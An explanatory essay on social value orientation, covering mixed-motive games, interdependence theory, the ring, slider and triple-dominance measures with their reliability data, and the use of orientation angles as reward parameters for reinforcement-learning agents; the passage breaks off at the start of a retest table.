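# Social value orientation as a human trait and as a reward parameter for learning agents

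## Mixed-motive games, social preferences and reward

Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to another's outcomes relative to their own when dividing resources. Some people take whatever pays them most and ignore what the other person gets. Others give up money so that a stranger gets more, and a few do so to leave the stranger with less. Social psychologists have measured these differences since the late 1960s. They often express SVO as an angle, where 0° means concern only for one's own outcome and 90° means concern only for the other person's. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses this angle as a parameter in the reward of artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

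Rational choice theory usually assumes that people maximise their own material gain and are indifferent to what others receive. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, treat this self-interest as one orientation among several. A person may also want to maximise the joint total, maximise their lead over the other person, or keep the two outcomes close together. On this view, SVO research extends rational choice theory without changing its logic, since a person with any of these aims can still choose consistently.

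Economists often use the term "social preferences", which is broader than SVO. In *Playing a Game or Making a Decision?*, Greiff, Ackermann and Murphy (2018) include under this term the wish to repay kindness, concern for one's image and preferences that depend on beliefs about others. They place SVO in a narrower class, distributional preferences, which people reveal when choosing how to allocate resources between themselves and someone else.

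### Mixed-motive games

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. The economist Thomas Schelling classified games by how the players' interests align. In a game of pure common interest, such as the cooperative card game Hanabi, the players win or lose together. In a game of pure conflict, such as Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a passage quoted by McKee and colleagues, Schelling explained that "mixed" refers to the relationship between players, who need one another but are also rivals, and not to any uncertainty about what they want.

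The standard example of a mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) uses a version with buttons. Two players sit in separate rooms, each with a black button and a red one. If both press black, each wins $1. If both press red, each loses $1. If only one presses red, that player wins $2 and the other loses $2.

| | Ben presses black | Ben presses red |
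|---|---|---|
| **Ann presses black** | Ann +1, Ben +1 | Ann −2, Ben +2 |
| **Ann presses red** | Ann +2, Ben −2 | Ann −1, Ben −1 |

Suppose Ann cares only about her own money. If Ben presses black, she gets $2 for pressing red and $1 for pressing black. If Ben presses red, she loses $1 by pressing red and $2 by pressing black. Red leaves her a dollar better off whatever Ben does, so it is her dominant choice. Ben faces the same payoffs. If he also cares only about his own money, they both press red and lose $1 each, although they would have won $1 each if both had pressed black.

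Robyn Dawes used these two features in 1980 to define a social dilemma as a situation in which not cooperating is everyone's dominant choice, but everyone ends up worse off if all make it. In *The psychology of social dilemmas*, Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) find this too narrow because it excludes games such as the Assurance Dilemma. There, each player does best when both cooperate, but a player who expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too. Neither choice is dominant, yet both players can still end up with the bad result if each expects the other to hold back. Their own definition also covers consequences that come later, as when a fishing crew gains today by taking all it can and the shared stock collapses years later.

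### Given and effective matrices

People do not always choose as the dollar figures alone would suggest. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed an explanation in 1978 as part of interdependence theory. A player first faces a "given matrix", the table of outcomes as the situation presents it. The player then re-evaluates each cell, taking into account what the other person gets there. This step, the outcome transformation, produces an "effective matrix", on which the player acts.

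The matrix above is Ann's given matrix. The next table shows her effective values for the four outcomes under three transformations. If Ann is selfish, she leaves her own payoffs unchanged. If she cares about joint gain, she replaces each payoff with the sum of hers and Ben's, and if she is competitive, she replaces it with hers minus Ben's.

| Result | Selfish (own) | Joint gain (own + Ben's) | Competitive (own − Ben's) |
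|---|---|---|---|
| Ann black, Ben black | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Ann black, Ben red | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Ann red, Ben black | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| Ann red, Ben red | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| **Ann's dominant choice** | red | black | red |

Under joint gain, black beats red by two points whatever Ben does, so Ann no longer faces a dilemma, even though the rules and the money have not changed. Under the competitive transformation, red beats black by four points, compared with one for a selfish player.

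An intermediate weight on Ben's payoff can also lead Ann to press black. Switching from red to black always costs her $1 and gives Ben $3 more, so she should press black if she values a dollar for Ben at more than a third of a dollar for herself. SVO is a matter of degree in this sense, and a small difference in weight can change a choice.

Kelley and Thibaut also described a player who wants to minimise the difference between the two outcomes. The outcomes are equal when both players press black or both press red, so a player who cares only about equality wants to match Ben's button and is indifferent between both winning and both losing. If the player also cares somewhat about money, the effective matrix can become an Assurance Dilemma, in which black is best if Ben presses black and red is best if he presses red. Ann's best choice then depends on what she expects Ben to do.

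Weighing outcomes is one of several transformations in the theory, and Borden lists two others from Kelley and Thibaut's book. A player can commit to a move early, which changes the other player's options. Or the two can adopt a rule over time, such as taking turns at an unpleasant chore, and judge the rule by its average result. Van Lange and colleagues report growing interest in a related shift, from short-term to long-term consequences for oneself. A person may therefore cooperate without giving any weight to the other's outcome. Kelley distinguished temporary, tactical transformations from those a person makes consistently across occasions, and SVO is one of the consistent ones.

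Borden doubted that the two-step process describes how people think. Kelley had tried to observe the process by asking 96 students to rate events in a relationship twice, first supposing that the partner had no preference and then that the partner had a clear one. He took the first rating as the given outcome and the second as the effective one. Borden objected that these are two different given situations. He also argued that the theory fits laboratory games better than life at home. An experimenter gives both players a complete table of outcomes that they have never seen before, whereas couples seldom know each other's outcomes precisely. And a man who has come to enjoy cooking because he does it with his wife has no separate "given" liking for it that he then transforms. Kelley maintained that the process was real. The distinction between given and effective outcomes is useful either way,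 but Borden's objection makes it hard to claim that anyone has observed a person's given matrix separately from the effective one.

### Why psychologists use one-sided choices

Ann's choice in the game depends on her preference, her expectations and her strategy, so a researcher can't infer her preference from this choice alone. If she presses red, she may be selfish or competitive, since both transformations lead to the same button, or she may care about equality and expect Ben to press red. If the game is to continue, a selfish Ann might press black in the hope that Ben will return the favour.

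The psychologists David Messick and Charles McClintock addressed this problem in 1968 with what they called decomposed games. The button game shows how the method works, because one can split its table into two separate gifts. Pressing black amounts to giving Ben $1 and taking nothing for oneself. Pressing red amounts to taking $1 for oneself and $2 away from Ben. If Ann and Ben each make one of these choices and the researcher adds up the results, every cell of the original table comes back. (When both press red, for example, each gains $1 and loses $2.)

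Now suppose that only Ann chooses, and Ben is a stranger who just receives the result. She has no reason to guess what he will do and nothing to gain by influencing him. If she still gives him the dollar, she probably gives his outcome some weight. Researchers can also offer allocations that no single Prisoner's Dilemma contains, including some where a selfish person and a competitive person would choose differently.

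The protection holds only if the choice is one-sided. In many psychological studies, both people choose at once and each is paid from both choices. Greiff and colleagues point out that this is still the original game, because the strategic dependence remains and the display merely draws attention away from it. They tested how much this matters by having 192 participants make the same six choices in four settings. In the first, fixed roles made one person the decider and the other the receiver. In the second, everyone chose and a random draw later settled whose choice would count. In the other two, both people's choices counted, and participants saw the separate allocations in one and the full payoff matrix in the other.

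Average generosity hardly differed between the two displays of the same game, but individuals' ranks changed a great deal. The rank correlation between people's scores under the two displays was 0.41, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank. It was even lower, 0.26, between the fixed-role choice and the matrix game. This supports keeping strategy out of the measurement, because a score from a full game is a weak predictor of the same person's one-sided choices. But removing the other person's reply does not remove every influence of the setting, since scores in the two truly one-sided settings correlated at only about 0.52.

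### Reward for agents that learn

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, called the reward. Its policy is the rule that links observations to actions, usually by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

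Later rewards normally count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward now.

In a Markov game, several agents learn in the same environment, and their combined actions determine each agent's reward and the environment's next state. In the games that McKee and colleagues use, five agents play together for 1,000 steps, and each sees only the area around itself. In one of these games, HarvestPatch, an agent gets a reward of +1 for every apple it collects. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many unharvested apples remain nearby, and a patch that has lost its last apple never recovers. An agent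 that takes the last apple gains +1 immediately, while leaving it brings a reward only later, and only if the others leave it too. The agents face the same tension as in the button game, but they have no payoff table and no single button for cooperation. To cooperate, they have to, among other things, repeatedly pass apples without collecting them.

The +1 for an apple is extrinsic reward, meaning that it comes from the environment. A designer can also build intrinsic reward into the agent, which then learns to maximise the two combined. McKee and colleagues base the intrinsic reward on the orientation angle. They subtract a penalty when the actual split of reward between an agent and the rest of the group differs from the split set by the agent's angle. Another option is to mix the agent's own reward with the others' in proportions set by the angle.

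McKee and colleagues draw the parallel with interdependence theory. Extrinsic reward corresponds to the given matrix, the term the designer adds corresponds to the outcome transformation, and the combined reward corresponds to the effective matrix. An agent fits the theory better than a person does in one respect. Borden objected that nobody could separate the given matrix from the effective one in a real couple, and that partners rarely know each other's outcomes. In an agent, the two are separate terms of a formula, which also includes the other players' rewards as exact numbers.

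The correspondence is weaker at the starting point, the given matrix. McKee and colleagues describe it as the payoffs set by the rules of a game, where an apple is worth +1 to every agent. Kelley and Thibaut's given matrix, as Van Lange and colleagues also describe it, already included a person's needs and skills, so an evening of cleaning could be a different given outcome for each partner.

Psychologists also infer a person's SVO weight from choices, whereas designers set an agent's weight first and see its choices only after long training among other learners. That training brings back the strategic dependence on others that decomposed games were meant to remove, because the policy that earns one agent the most reward depends on what the others have learned to do. Psychologists treat SVO as a disposition that persists over time and across situations. The angle in an agent's reward is constant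 because the designer fixed it, which does not show that the agent's conduct will carry over in the same way. It is therefore unclear how much of what psychologists mean by SVO a designer sets by choosing an agent's angle.

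## Orientation as an angle, and the ring measure

In their decomposed games of 1968, Messick and McClintock treated selfish, joint-gain and competitive preferences as separate aims. In 1973 Griesinger and Livingston placed these aims on one continuous scale. They drew every possible allocation as a point on a plane, with the chooser's own outcome s on the horizontal axis and the other person's outcome o on the vertical axis. A preference is an arrow from the origin, pointing in the direction the chooser would most like the outcome to move. The angle θ between this arrow and the positive horizontal axis is the person's orientation angle.

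### How the angle values an allocation

For a person with orientation angle θ, an allocation has the value

V = s · cos θ + o · sin θ

A person with orientation θ gives weight cos θ to their own outcome and sin θ to the other person's. At 30° these weights are about 0.87 and 0.50. Keeping $10 and leaving the other person $4 is worth 10.7 to them, while keeping $8 and leaving $9 is worth 11.4. A person at 30° therefore gives up $2 so that the other gets $5 more.

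The formula also gives the most the person will give up for the other to get one unit more. If they give up an amount g, the value changes by −g · cos θ + sin θ, which is zero when g = sin θ / cos θ = tan θ. This limit is 0 at 0°, about 0.41 at 22.5° and 1 at 45°, and it grows without bound as the angle approaches 90°. At −45° it is −1, which means the person will give up as much as a dollar to take a dollar away from the other. Ann's threshold in the button game, a third of a dollar for each dollar of Ben's, corresponds to an angle of 18.4°, and she presses black if her own angle is larger.

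Economists often express the same preference as a weight instead of an angle. In *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) model a person's utility as their own payoff plus α times the other's payoff, minus a term for inequality. Without the inequality term, α equals tan θ.

This exchange rate is the same wherever the person starts, so allocations of equal value lie on straight lines at right angles to the arrow. The lines are vertical for a selfish person, who does not care about the other's outcome. At 45°, they slope down one unit for each unit across. Straight lines are a strong assumption about people. They imply that someone will give up just as much to help a stranger who is already richer as to help one who is poorer, which is not true of a person who cares about equality.

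The angle also leaves out how much the person cares about the money overall. Doubling both weights doubles the value of every option but doesn't change which one the person chooses. Two people at 45° both count the other's dollar the same as their own, but the money may matter much more to one of them.

### The circle of orientations

The arrow can point anywhere on a full circle. *Social Propensities* (MacCoun and Polcz, 2017) shows eight named orientations spaced 45° apart on the circle.

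| Angle | Orientation | What the person maximises |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruistic | the other's outcome |
| 45° | Prosocial, or cooperative | the sum of both outcomes |
| 0° | Individualistic | their own outcome |
| −45° | Competitive | their own outcome minus the other's |
| −90° | Sadistic | the other's loss |
| −135° | Sadomasochistic | the combined loss of both |
| 180° | Masochistic | their own loss |
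| 135° | Martyr | the other's outcome minus their own |

MacCoun and Polcz prefer labels that name the strategy rather than the person, such as "MaxJoint" instead of "prosocial". They argue that people can be prosocial in many ways, while MaxJoint means only that someone gives both outcomes equal weight.

The model needs an angle and not just the exchange rate tan θ, because opposite preferences have the same rate. The tangent is 1 both at 45°, where a person wants both sides to gain, and at −135°, where a person wants both to lose. It can be read as an exchange rate only where a person's own outcome has a positive weight. In the left half of the circle that weight is negative, and people would give up money for no one's benefit or even to harm both sides. Most people seem to be in the right half or at its edge, since Murphy and colleagues list the altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and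 competitive orientations as those most often reported in the literature.

Designers of artificial agents sometimes use even less of the circle. In *RACE-SM*, Poots (2024) trained a simulated car to merge onto a motorway, with a reward that weighs the car's own progress against its effect on surrounding traffic. He cites Griesinger and Livingston's model but restricts the angle to between 0° and 90°. Within this range, the reward can produce any degree of selfishness or generosity, but it never rewards the car for holding up another driver as an end in itself.

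### Preference direction and outcome location

The orientation angle θ is the direction of a preference in the plane. It is different from the outcome angle, which is the angle at which an actual pair of outcomes lies, seen from the origin. McKee and colleagues call the outcome angle the "reward angle".

The two angles coincide when a person can choose any point on a circle around the origin. Let the circle have radius R, so that the option at angle φ pays R · cos φ to the chooser and R · sin φ to the other. Its value is

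V = R (cos φ · cos θ + sin φ · sin θ) = R · cos(φ − θ)

This is largest when φ equals θ, so a person at 30° picks the point at 30°, and a researcher can infer the person's preference directly from that choice.

Suppose the same person has $10 to divide with a stranger. The options lie on a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Each dollar the person gives away lowers the value by 0.87 and raises it by only 0.50, so they keep all ten. The outcome (10, 0) lies at 0°, although the person's preference angle is 30°. Anyone with an angle between −45° and 45° would produce the same outcome. Someone with an angle above 45° would give everything away, producing an outcome at 90°. An even split is among the best choices only at exactly 45°, where all splits are equally good.

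The outcome angle also depends on where zero lies. Ackermann and colleagues gave 148 people a single choice among four allocations, one for each of the common orientations. The allocations lie on a circle centred at (50, 50) rather than (0, 0).

| Payoff to self, other | Orientation that prefers it | Angle seen from (50, 50) | Angle seen from (0, 0) | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85, 15 | Competitive | −45° | 10° | 4.1% |
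| 100, 50 | Individualistic | 0° | 27° | 16.9% |
| 85, 85 | Prosocial | 45° | 45° | 73.6% |
| 50, 100 | Altruistic | 90° | 63° | 5.4% |

If people follow the linear formula, adding 50 to every payoff changes none of their choices, because it raises the value of every option by the same amount. Each option still lies at the angle of the orientation that prefers it, provided the angle is measured from the new centre. Measured from zero, a purely selfish person's choice lies at 27° and a competitive person's at 10°, so both people look mildly generous. To infer a preference from an outcome, a researcher has to know which other outcomes were possible.

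People might instead follow the "ideal angle" rule that MacCoun and Polcz describe, favouring the allocation whose outcome angle is closest to a target. Given a choice between (10, 9) and (1, 1), someone who follows the linear formula at 45° takes (10, 9) because its total is much larger. Someone whose ideal angle is 45° takes (1, 1) because it lies exactly at 45°, while (10, 9) lies at 42°. When all the options lie on a circle centred on the origin, however, both rules favour the option nearest in angle, so those choices can't show which rule a person follows.

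### The ring measure

Psychologists use the circle to test a person's orientation. Wim Liebrand used a version of this test in 1984, and in 1988 he and McClintock published a computerised procedure, the ring measure. The usual version has 24 questions, each offering a choice between two neighbouring allocations on the circle. A sample question in UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* offers either $14.50 for oneself and a loss of $3.90 for the other person, or $13.00 and a loss of $7.00. The second option costs the chooser $1.50 more and the other person $3.10 more, so it appeals to someone who wants a bigger lead over the other person.

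Because the options lie on a circle, each choice shows which side of a dividing line the person's angle falls on. *Personality Variables*, a guide to research instruments, gives an example with options farther apart than usual. One option, at 0°, gives 100 points to oneself and none to the other person, and the second, at 45°, gives 71 points to each. People with angles near this part of the circle should choose the first option if their angle is below 22.5° and the second if it is above. With 24 equally spaced options, neighbours are only 15° apart, and the questions together cover the whole circle.

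To score the test, the researcher adds up the amounts the person chose for themselves and, separately, the amounts they chose for the other person. The two totals form a vector. Its angle is the person's measured orientation, and its length shows how consistently they chose.

This works because the 24 points cancel out, so the gains and losses would add up to zero if a person picked every point once. A perfectly consistent chooser picks the point nearest their own angle twice, because it wins against both neighbours. They never pick the point directly opposite, and they pick each of the others once. Their choices add up to a vector twice as long as the circle's radius, pointing at their favourite point. Someone who flips a coin for every question usually ends up with a vector about 30 percent of that length. *Personality Variables* reports that researchers often drop participants whose vector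 is shorter than 60 percent of the consistent chooser's. Coin-flippers would pass that limit only about three times in a hundred.

Perfectly consistent answers can produce only 24 different scores, 15° apart, so someone whose orientation is 20° gets the same score as someone whose orientation is 15°. Scores in between come from answers that fit no single direction. The measure is therefore less finely graded than a score in degrees suggests.

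Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues (1986), in *Value Orientation and Conformity*, used a longer version with 32 choices from two circles, with radii of $7.00 and $8.50. They also checked consistency differently, classifying a person only if more than 60 percent of their choices fitted one of two broad orientations. Of 133 participants, 126 met this threshold, and on average 88 percent of their choices fitted their orientation.

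Researchers usually turn angles into categories by cutting the circle halfway between the ideal types. This puts individualists between −22.5° and 22.5°, cooperators between 22.5° and 67.5°, and altruists between 67.5° and 112.5°. Liebrand and colleagues merged the bands into two, labelling everyone from 22.5° to 112.5° a cooperator (58 people) and everyone from −67.5° to 22.5° a defector (68 people).

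These categories discard information that can matter for a choice. Ann presses black in the button game at any angle above 18.4°, so at 20° she would cooperate even though she counts as an individualist. The same label covers people who would give up 40 cents so that a stranger gets a dollar and people who would pay 40 cents to destroy a stranger's dollar.

Still, the orientation groups do behave differently. Liebrand (1984), in *The effect of social motives, communication and group size on behaviour*, had groups of seven and of twenty people draw on a shared resource. Competitive participants took the most, followed by individualists, who also took more than the average. Cooperative and altruistic participants took the least. In the 1986 study, participants whom the test had labelled defectors defected more often across three group games.

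### Weaknesses of the ring measure

The ring measure covers the whole circle. MacCoun and Polcz count this as its main advantage, but it also makes the measure inefficient. Every pair of neighbours has a mirror image on the opposite side of the circle, which offers the same trade with the signs reversed. For someone who follows the linear formula, the 24 questions contain only 12 trades, each asked twice. Six of the questions, covering three trades, separate only people in the rare regions beyond 90° or below −45°. Everyone else should answer them the same way, so these questions are at best a check on attention.

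The mirrored questions also involve negative amounts. A person who treats losses differently from gains may answer the two halves differently and get a shorter vector, even if they know what they want. *Personality Variables* points out that researchers can avoid negative amounts by moving the centre of the circle.

The length of the vector tests only one kind of consistency, whether a single direction explains all the choices. Someone who always picks the more equal of the two allocations makes choices that pull towards 45° on one side of the circle and towards −135° on the other, so the two halves cancel and the vector has length zero. Researchers using the measure would discard this person as inconsistent, although the person followed one rule throughout. MacCoun and Polcz also note that the ring measure cannot distinguish inequality aversion from a preference for joint gain.

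They also report a problem that is probably not real. In their account of data from Murphy and colleagues, the ring measure classes 58 percent of people as individualistic and 36 percent as prosocial, the reverse of what the other tests suggest. But the original table for that session has 58 percent prosocial and 36 percent individualistic. The two figures seem to have been swapped, and the ring measure's shares are close to those of the other tests.

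The more serious doubts concern individual scores. Murphy and colleagues gave the ring measure to 44 people twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of angles correlated at 0.60, and 30 people landed in the same category both times. Eight moved from individualistic to prosocial and three moved the other way. The researchers could assign a category to nearly everyone, but only 55 percent of participants gave internally consistent answers. All the amounts in the study lay between 0 and 100, so negative amounts can't explain the inconsistency. The sample was small, but nearly all the same people answered consistently on the slider measure, which the researchers had designed to replace the ring. This suggests that most of them had a stable preference and that the ring's questions were a poor way to elicit it.

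## The slider measure and its reliability

Murphy and colleagues published the slider measure in 2011. It also produces an angle, but it has only six questions and covers only the part of the circle between competition and altruism. In each question, the respondent picks a point along a line of allocations instead of choosing between two.

### The six items

The items are based on the four allocations that Ackermann and colleagues offered as a single choice. These allocations lie on a circle centred at (50, 50), and each of the six lines connecting a pair of them is one item.

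In the online version, people move a slider and watch both amounts change. In the paper version, Murphy and colleagues print nine evenly spaced options along each line, rounded to whole numbers. The table gives the first, middle and last option of each item, with the respondent's own payoff before the other person's.

| Item | Endpoints | First option | Middle option | Last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
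| 1 | Prosocial to competitive | 85/85 | 85/50 | 85/15 |
| 2 | Competitive to individualistic | 85/15 | 93/33 | 100/50 |
| 3 | Altruistic to prosocial | 50/100 | 68/93 | 85/85 |
| 4 | Altruistic to competitive | 50/100 | 68/58 | 85/15 |
| 5 | Individualistic to altruistic | 100/50 | 75/75 | 50/100 |
| 6 | Individualistic to prosocial | 100/50 | 93/68 | 85/85 |

The items differ in how much it costs the respondent to benefit the other person. In item 6, moving from one end of the slider to the other costs the respondent $15 and gives the other person $35, or 43 cents for each dollar the other person gains. Each dollar costs 41 cents in item 4, $1 in item 5 and $2.33 in item 3. In item 1 it costs nothing, because the respondent gets $85 whatever they choose. In item 2, a competitive respondent can give up $15 to reduce the other person's payoff by $35.

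Respondents mark their choice on the line and then write down both amounts, so the researcher can check whether they understood the task. An optional set of nine more items separates people who want joint gain from people who want equality.

### Scoring a respondent

The score is the angle of a person's average allocation, seen from the centre of the circle:

score = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

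Suppose an invented respondent, Maya, makes these choices:

| Item | Maya | Other | Endpoint she leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 | prosocial, over competitive |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | individualistic, over competitive |
| 3 | 85 | 85 | prosocial, over altruistic |
| 4 | 63 | 68 | altruistic, over competitive |
| 5 | 81 | 69 | individualistic, over altruistic |
| 6 | 91 | 72 | prosocial, over individualistic |
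| **Mean** | **84.2** | **71.5** | |

Subtracting 50 from each mean leaves 34.2 for Maya and 21.5 for the other person. The ratio is 0.63 and her score is 32.2°. Moving one step further in item 5, to 75 each, would raise her score by about two degrees.

Subtracting 50 means the angle is measured from the circle's centre. Without this step, someone who always took the most money for themselves could score 31°, nearly the same as Maya, instead of about 8°. When researchers rescale the payoffs, they have to rescale the 50 as well.

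*A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation Slider Measure*, a software manual by Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019), takes the tangent of the score to get a weight on the other person's payoff. Maya's weight is 0.63, meaning she values each dollar the other person gets at 63 cents. Someone who followed the linear formula with that weight would choose an endpoint of every line. In item 6, where giving the other person a dollar costs 43 cents, they would choose 85/85, but Maya chose 91/72. The weight therefore summarizes her choices but doesn't predict each one.

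Researchers who want categories use these limits:

| Score | Category |
|---|---|
| Above 57.15° | Altruistic |
| 22.45° to 57.15° | Prosocial |
| −12.04° to 22.45° | Individualistic |
| Below −12.04° | Competitive |

Murphy and colleagues calculated the score of a perfectly consistent person of each type and set the category boundaries halfway between the scores of neighbouring types. These boundaries differ from those of the ring measure because the six lines cover only one side of the circle. Possible scores range from −16.26° to 61.39°, so the competitive and altruistic categories are each only about four degrees wide.

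### Checking for consistent answers

Each item compares two of the four original allocations, and a choice nearer to one end shows which of the two the person prefers. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. Preferences that meet this condition are transitive and rank the four allocations. Maya's ranking is prosocial, individualistic, altruistic, competitive, which was the most common ranking in Murphy and colleagues' sample, at 27 percent.

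If Maya had leaned towards the altruistic end in item 3 and kept her other answers, she would prefer altruistic to prosocial, prosocial to individualistic and individualistic to altruistic. No ranking fits these preferences, so a researcher would suspect that she had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention.

In Murphy and colleagues' sample, 98 percent of people gave transitive answers, but in later samples around 10 percent of people did not. The transitivity check also misses some careless people. Six choices between two ends can produce 64 patterns, of which 24 are transitive, so someone who picked an end at random each time would pass 37.5 percent of the time.

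Random answers matter because they produce ordinary-looking scores. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (Bakker and Dijkstra, 2021) examined how the slider, the ring and the older triple-dominance questionnaire classify them. The slider classified the vast majority of random responses as cooperative or individualistic, and few as altruistic or competitive.

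This happens because each of the four original allocations is an endpoint of three lines, so random choices average out to the mean of all four, 80 for oneself and 62.5 for the other. Seen from (50, 50), this point lies at 22.6°, almost exactly on the border between individualistic and prosocial. Careless respondents therefore end up in the two largest categories, where they go unnoticed.

Bakker and Dijkstra propose better ways of filtering out inconsistent answers for all three measures. For the slider, they use the distance between a person's average allocation and the centre of the circle, since contradictory choices pull the average towards the centre. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, dropped respondents whose distance was below 35. Maya's distance is 40.4, while the average for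 random responses is 32.5. This filter also removes anyone who ticks the leftmost option in every item, who would otherwise score 30.5° and count as prosocial, although their answers also fail the transitivity check.

### Triple dominance and the cost of categories

The triple-dominance measure, which Paul Van Lange and colleagues introduced in 1997, sorts people into three categories and gives no angle. It has nine questions with three options each. In one of them, the respondent can take 480 points and give the other person 480, take 540 and give 280, or take 480 and give 80. The first option splits the points equally and has the largest total, the second gives the respondent the most points, and the third gives them the biggest lead over the other person. Anyone who chooses the same type of option at least six times is placed in the corresponding category, and everyone else is left unclassified.

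The nine questions nearly repeat one question. In the example, someone who chooses the prosocial option over the individualistic one gives up 60 points and the other person gains 200, or 30 cents per dollar. Across all nine questions, this ratio varies only between 24 and 37 cents per dollar. If people follow the linear formula, someone who would pay up to 50 cents for the other person to get a dollar gives the same nine answers as someone who would pay up to $1.50. A person who gives five prosocial and four individualistic answers gets no label, though they may be between the two types.

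Sorting slider scores into categories loses information, as it does with the ring. In de Matos Fernandes and colleagues' data, the four categories accounted for 81 percent of the variance in slider scores, and a division into prosocial and "proself" people accounted for 77 percent, so about a fifth of the variation between people is lost.

Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors*, found that the continuous slider score was a better-fitting predictor of each of four outcomes than the categories from either measure. Three of the outcomes concerned trust in other people. The fourth was a task in which participants picked an object, such as a cap or a pen, and could leave the next person a choice or take the only one of its kind.

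### Where the measures disagree

Murphy and colleagues found that the slider put people in the same category as the triple-dominance measure 74 percent of the time, and in the same category as the ring 75 percent of the time. The slider and ring angles correlated at 0.65 on average, slightly higher than the correlation between ring angles measured on two occasions. Because both measures are imprecise, the correlation between them could hardly have been above 0.74, so they seem to measure nearly the same thing.

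Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the triple-dominance measure in a much larger sample of 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. The triple-dominance measure left 1,349 of them unclassified. The table shows how the other 6,672 scored on both measures.

| | Triple dominance: prosocial | Triple dominance: individualistic | Triple dominance: competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
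| **Slider: prosocial** | 2,934 | 606 | 215 |
| **Slider: individualistic** | 647 | 1,546 | 532 |
| **Slider: competitive** | 13 | 13 | 166 |

The two measures put 69.6 percent of these people in the same category. Two measures that each put most people in the same large category will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it was 0.46. Liu and colleagues estimate that agreement could have reached only about 80 percent, because people don't answer either measure in exactly the same way twice.

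About as many people were prosocial on the triple-dominance measure and individualistic on the slider as the reverse. The disagreement about who was competitive was one-sided. Of the 913 people classified as competitive on the triple-dominance measure, only 166 were competitive on the slider, while 532 were individualistic and 215 were prosocial.

Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the slider's items. A competitor and an individualist want different things only in items 1 and 2. In the other four, both choose the same end of the line, because the option that pays them most also gives them the biggest lead. A perfectly consistent competitor still gets the competitive label, but the category is so narrow that moving three steps towards generosity in item 1, from 85/15 to 85/41, would classify them as an individualist.

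Competing also costs more in item 2 of the slider than in most triple-dominance questions. A person gives up 43 cents, rather than about 30, for each dollar they take from the other person. Someone willing to give up at most 35 cents should therefore count as competitive on the triple-dominance measure and individualistic on the slider, even if they answer both without error.

Neither point explains the 215 people who counted as competitive on one measure and prosocial on the other. In item 1, competitors can cut the other person's payoff from 85 to 15 without changing their own. If all the triple-dominance competitors had done so, their average angle on this item would have been about −45°. It was −1°, halfway between the competitive and prosocial ends. Evidently, many of them did not take this chance to get further ahead.

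Liu and colleagues suggest that a slider might discourage competitive choices, or that a separate competitive option might invite them. They think the first effect is more important, because people labeled competitive also behaved differently from individualists in the task with the caps and pens. People labeled competitive left the next person a choice 51 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for individualists and 68 percent for prosocial people. The label is therefore informative, but the group could still include many people who are not competitors.

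### How common each orientation is

The estimated number of competitors therefore depends on the measure. The table gives percentages of all scored respondents, with the few altruists counted as prosocial.

| Sample and measure | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, triple dominance (first session) | 59 | 21 | 2 | 18 |
| Murphy and colleagues, slider (second session) | 58 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
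| Liu and colleagues, triple dominance | 45 | 27 | 11 | 17 |
| Liu and colleagues, slider | 56 | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| De Matos Fernandes and colleagues, slider (first month) | 67 | 33 | under 1 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 50 to 60 percent of people are usually prosocial, 20 to 30 percent individualistic and 5 to 10 percent competitive. Prosocial people are the largest group in all the samples, and individualists are the second largest.

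The competitive share also varies widely by country. Among people the triple-dominance measure could classify, Liu and colleagues found 3.3 percent competitors in Sweden, 22.5 percent in Argentina and 31.0 percent in South Africa. Agreement with the slider was lower where competitors were more common, and ranged from 81 percent in Switzerland to 48 percent in South Africa. Some national samples were small and nearly all consisted of students, so these figures are not estimates for whole populations.

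Slider scores cluster around two values, which were near 8° and 35° in de Matos Fernandes and colleagues' sample. The lower value is typical of individualists, who take the most money for themselves whenever their choice affects their own payoff, but let the other person have 85 in item 1, where generosity costs them nothing.

### Stability over time

If social value orientation is a trait, people should score similarly when they are measured again. Murphy and colleagues recruited 56 people for three sessions, each a week apart. In each session, the researchers drew four people by lottery and carried out one of their decisions, which earned them 81.70 Swiss francs on average. Forty-six people completed the slider twice. Their two scores correlated at 0.92, and 41 of them stayed in the same category.

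The ring's correlation in the same study was only 0.60, but its two tests were two weeks apart. Bakker and Dijkstra made a fairer comparison by retesting 88 students on all three measures after three months. The slider was again the most reliable, though by a smaller margin. According to de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, 78 percent of the students stayed in the same category on the slider, 71 percent on the ring and 67 percent on the triple-dominance measure.

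De Matos Fernandes and colleagues also collected results from other slider retests by Ackermann and Murphy, Höglinger and Wehrli, and Reyna and colleagues. The table shows these results alongside their own.

| Study | People | Interval | Correlation |
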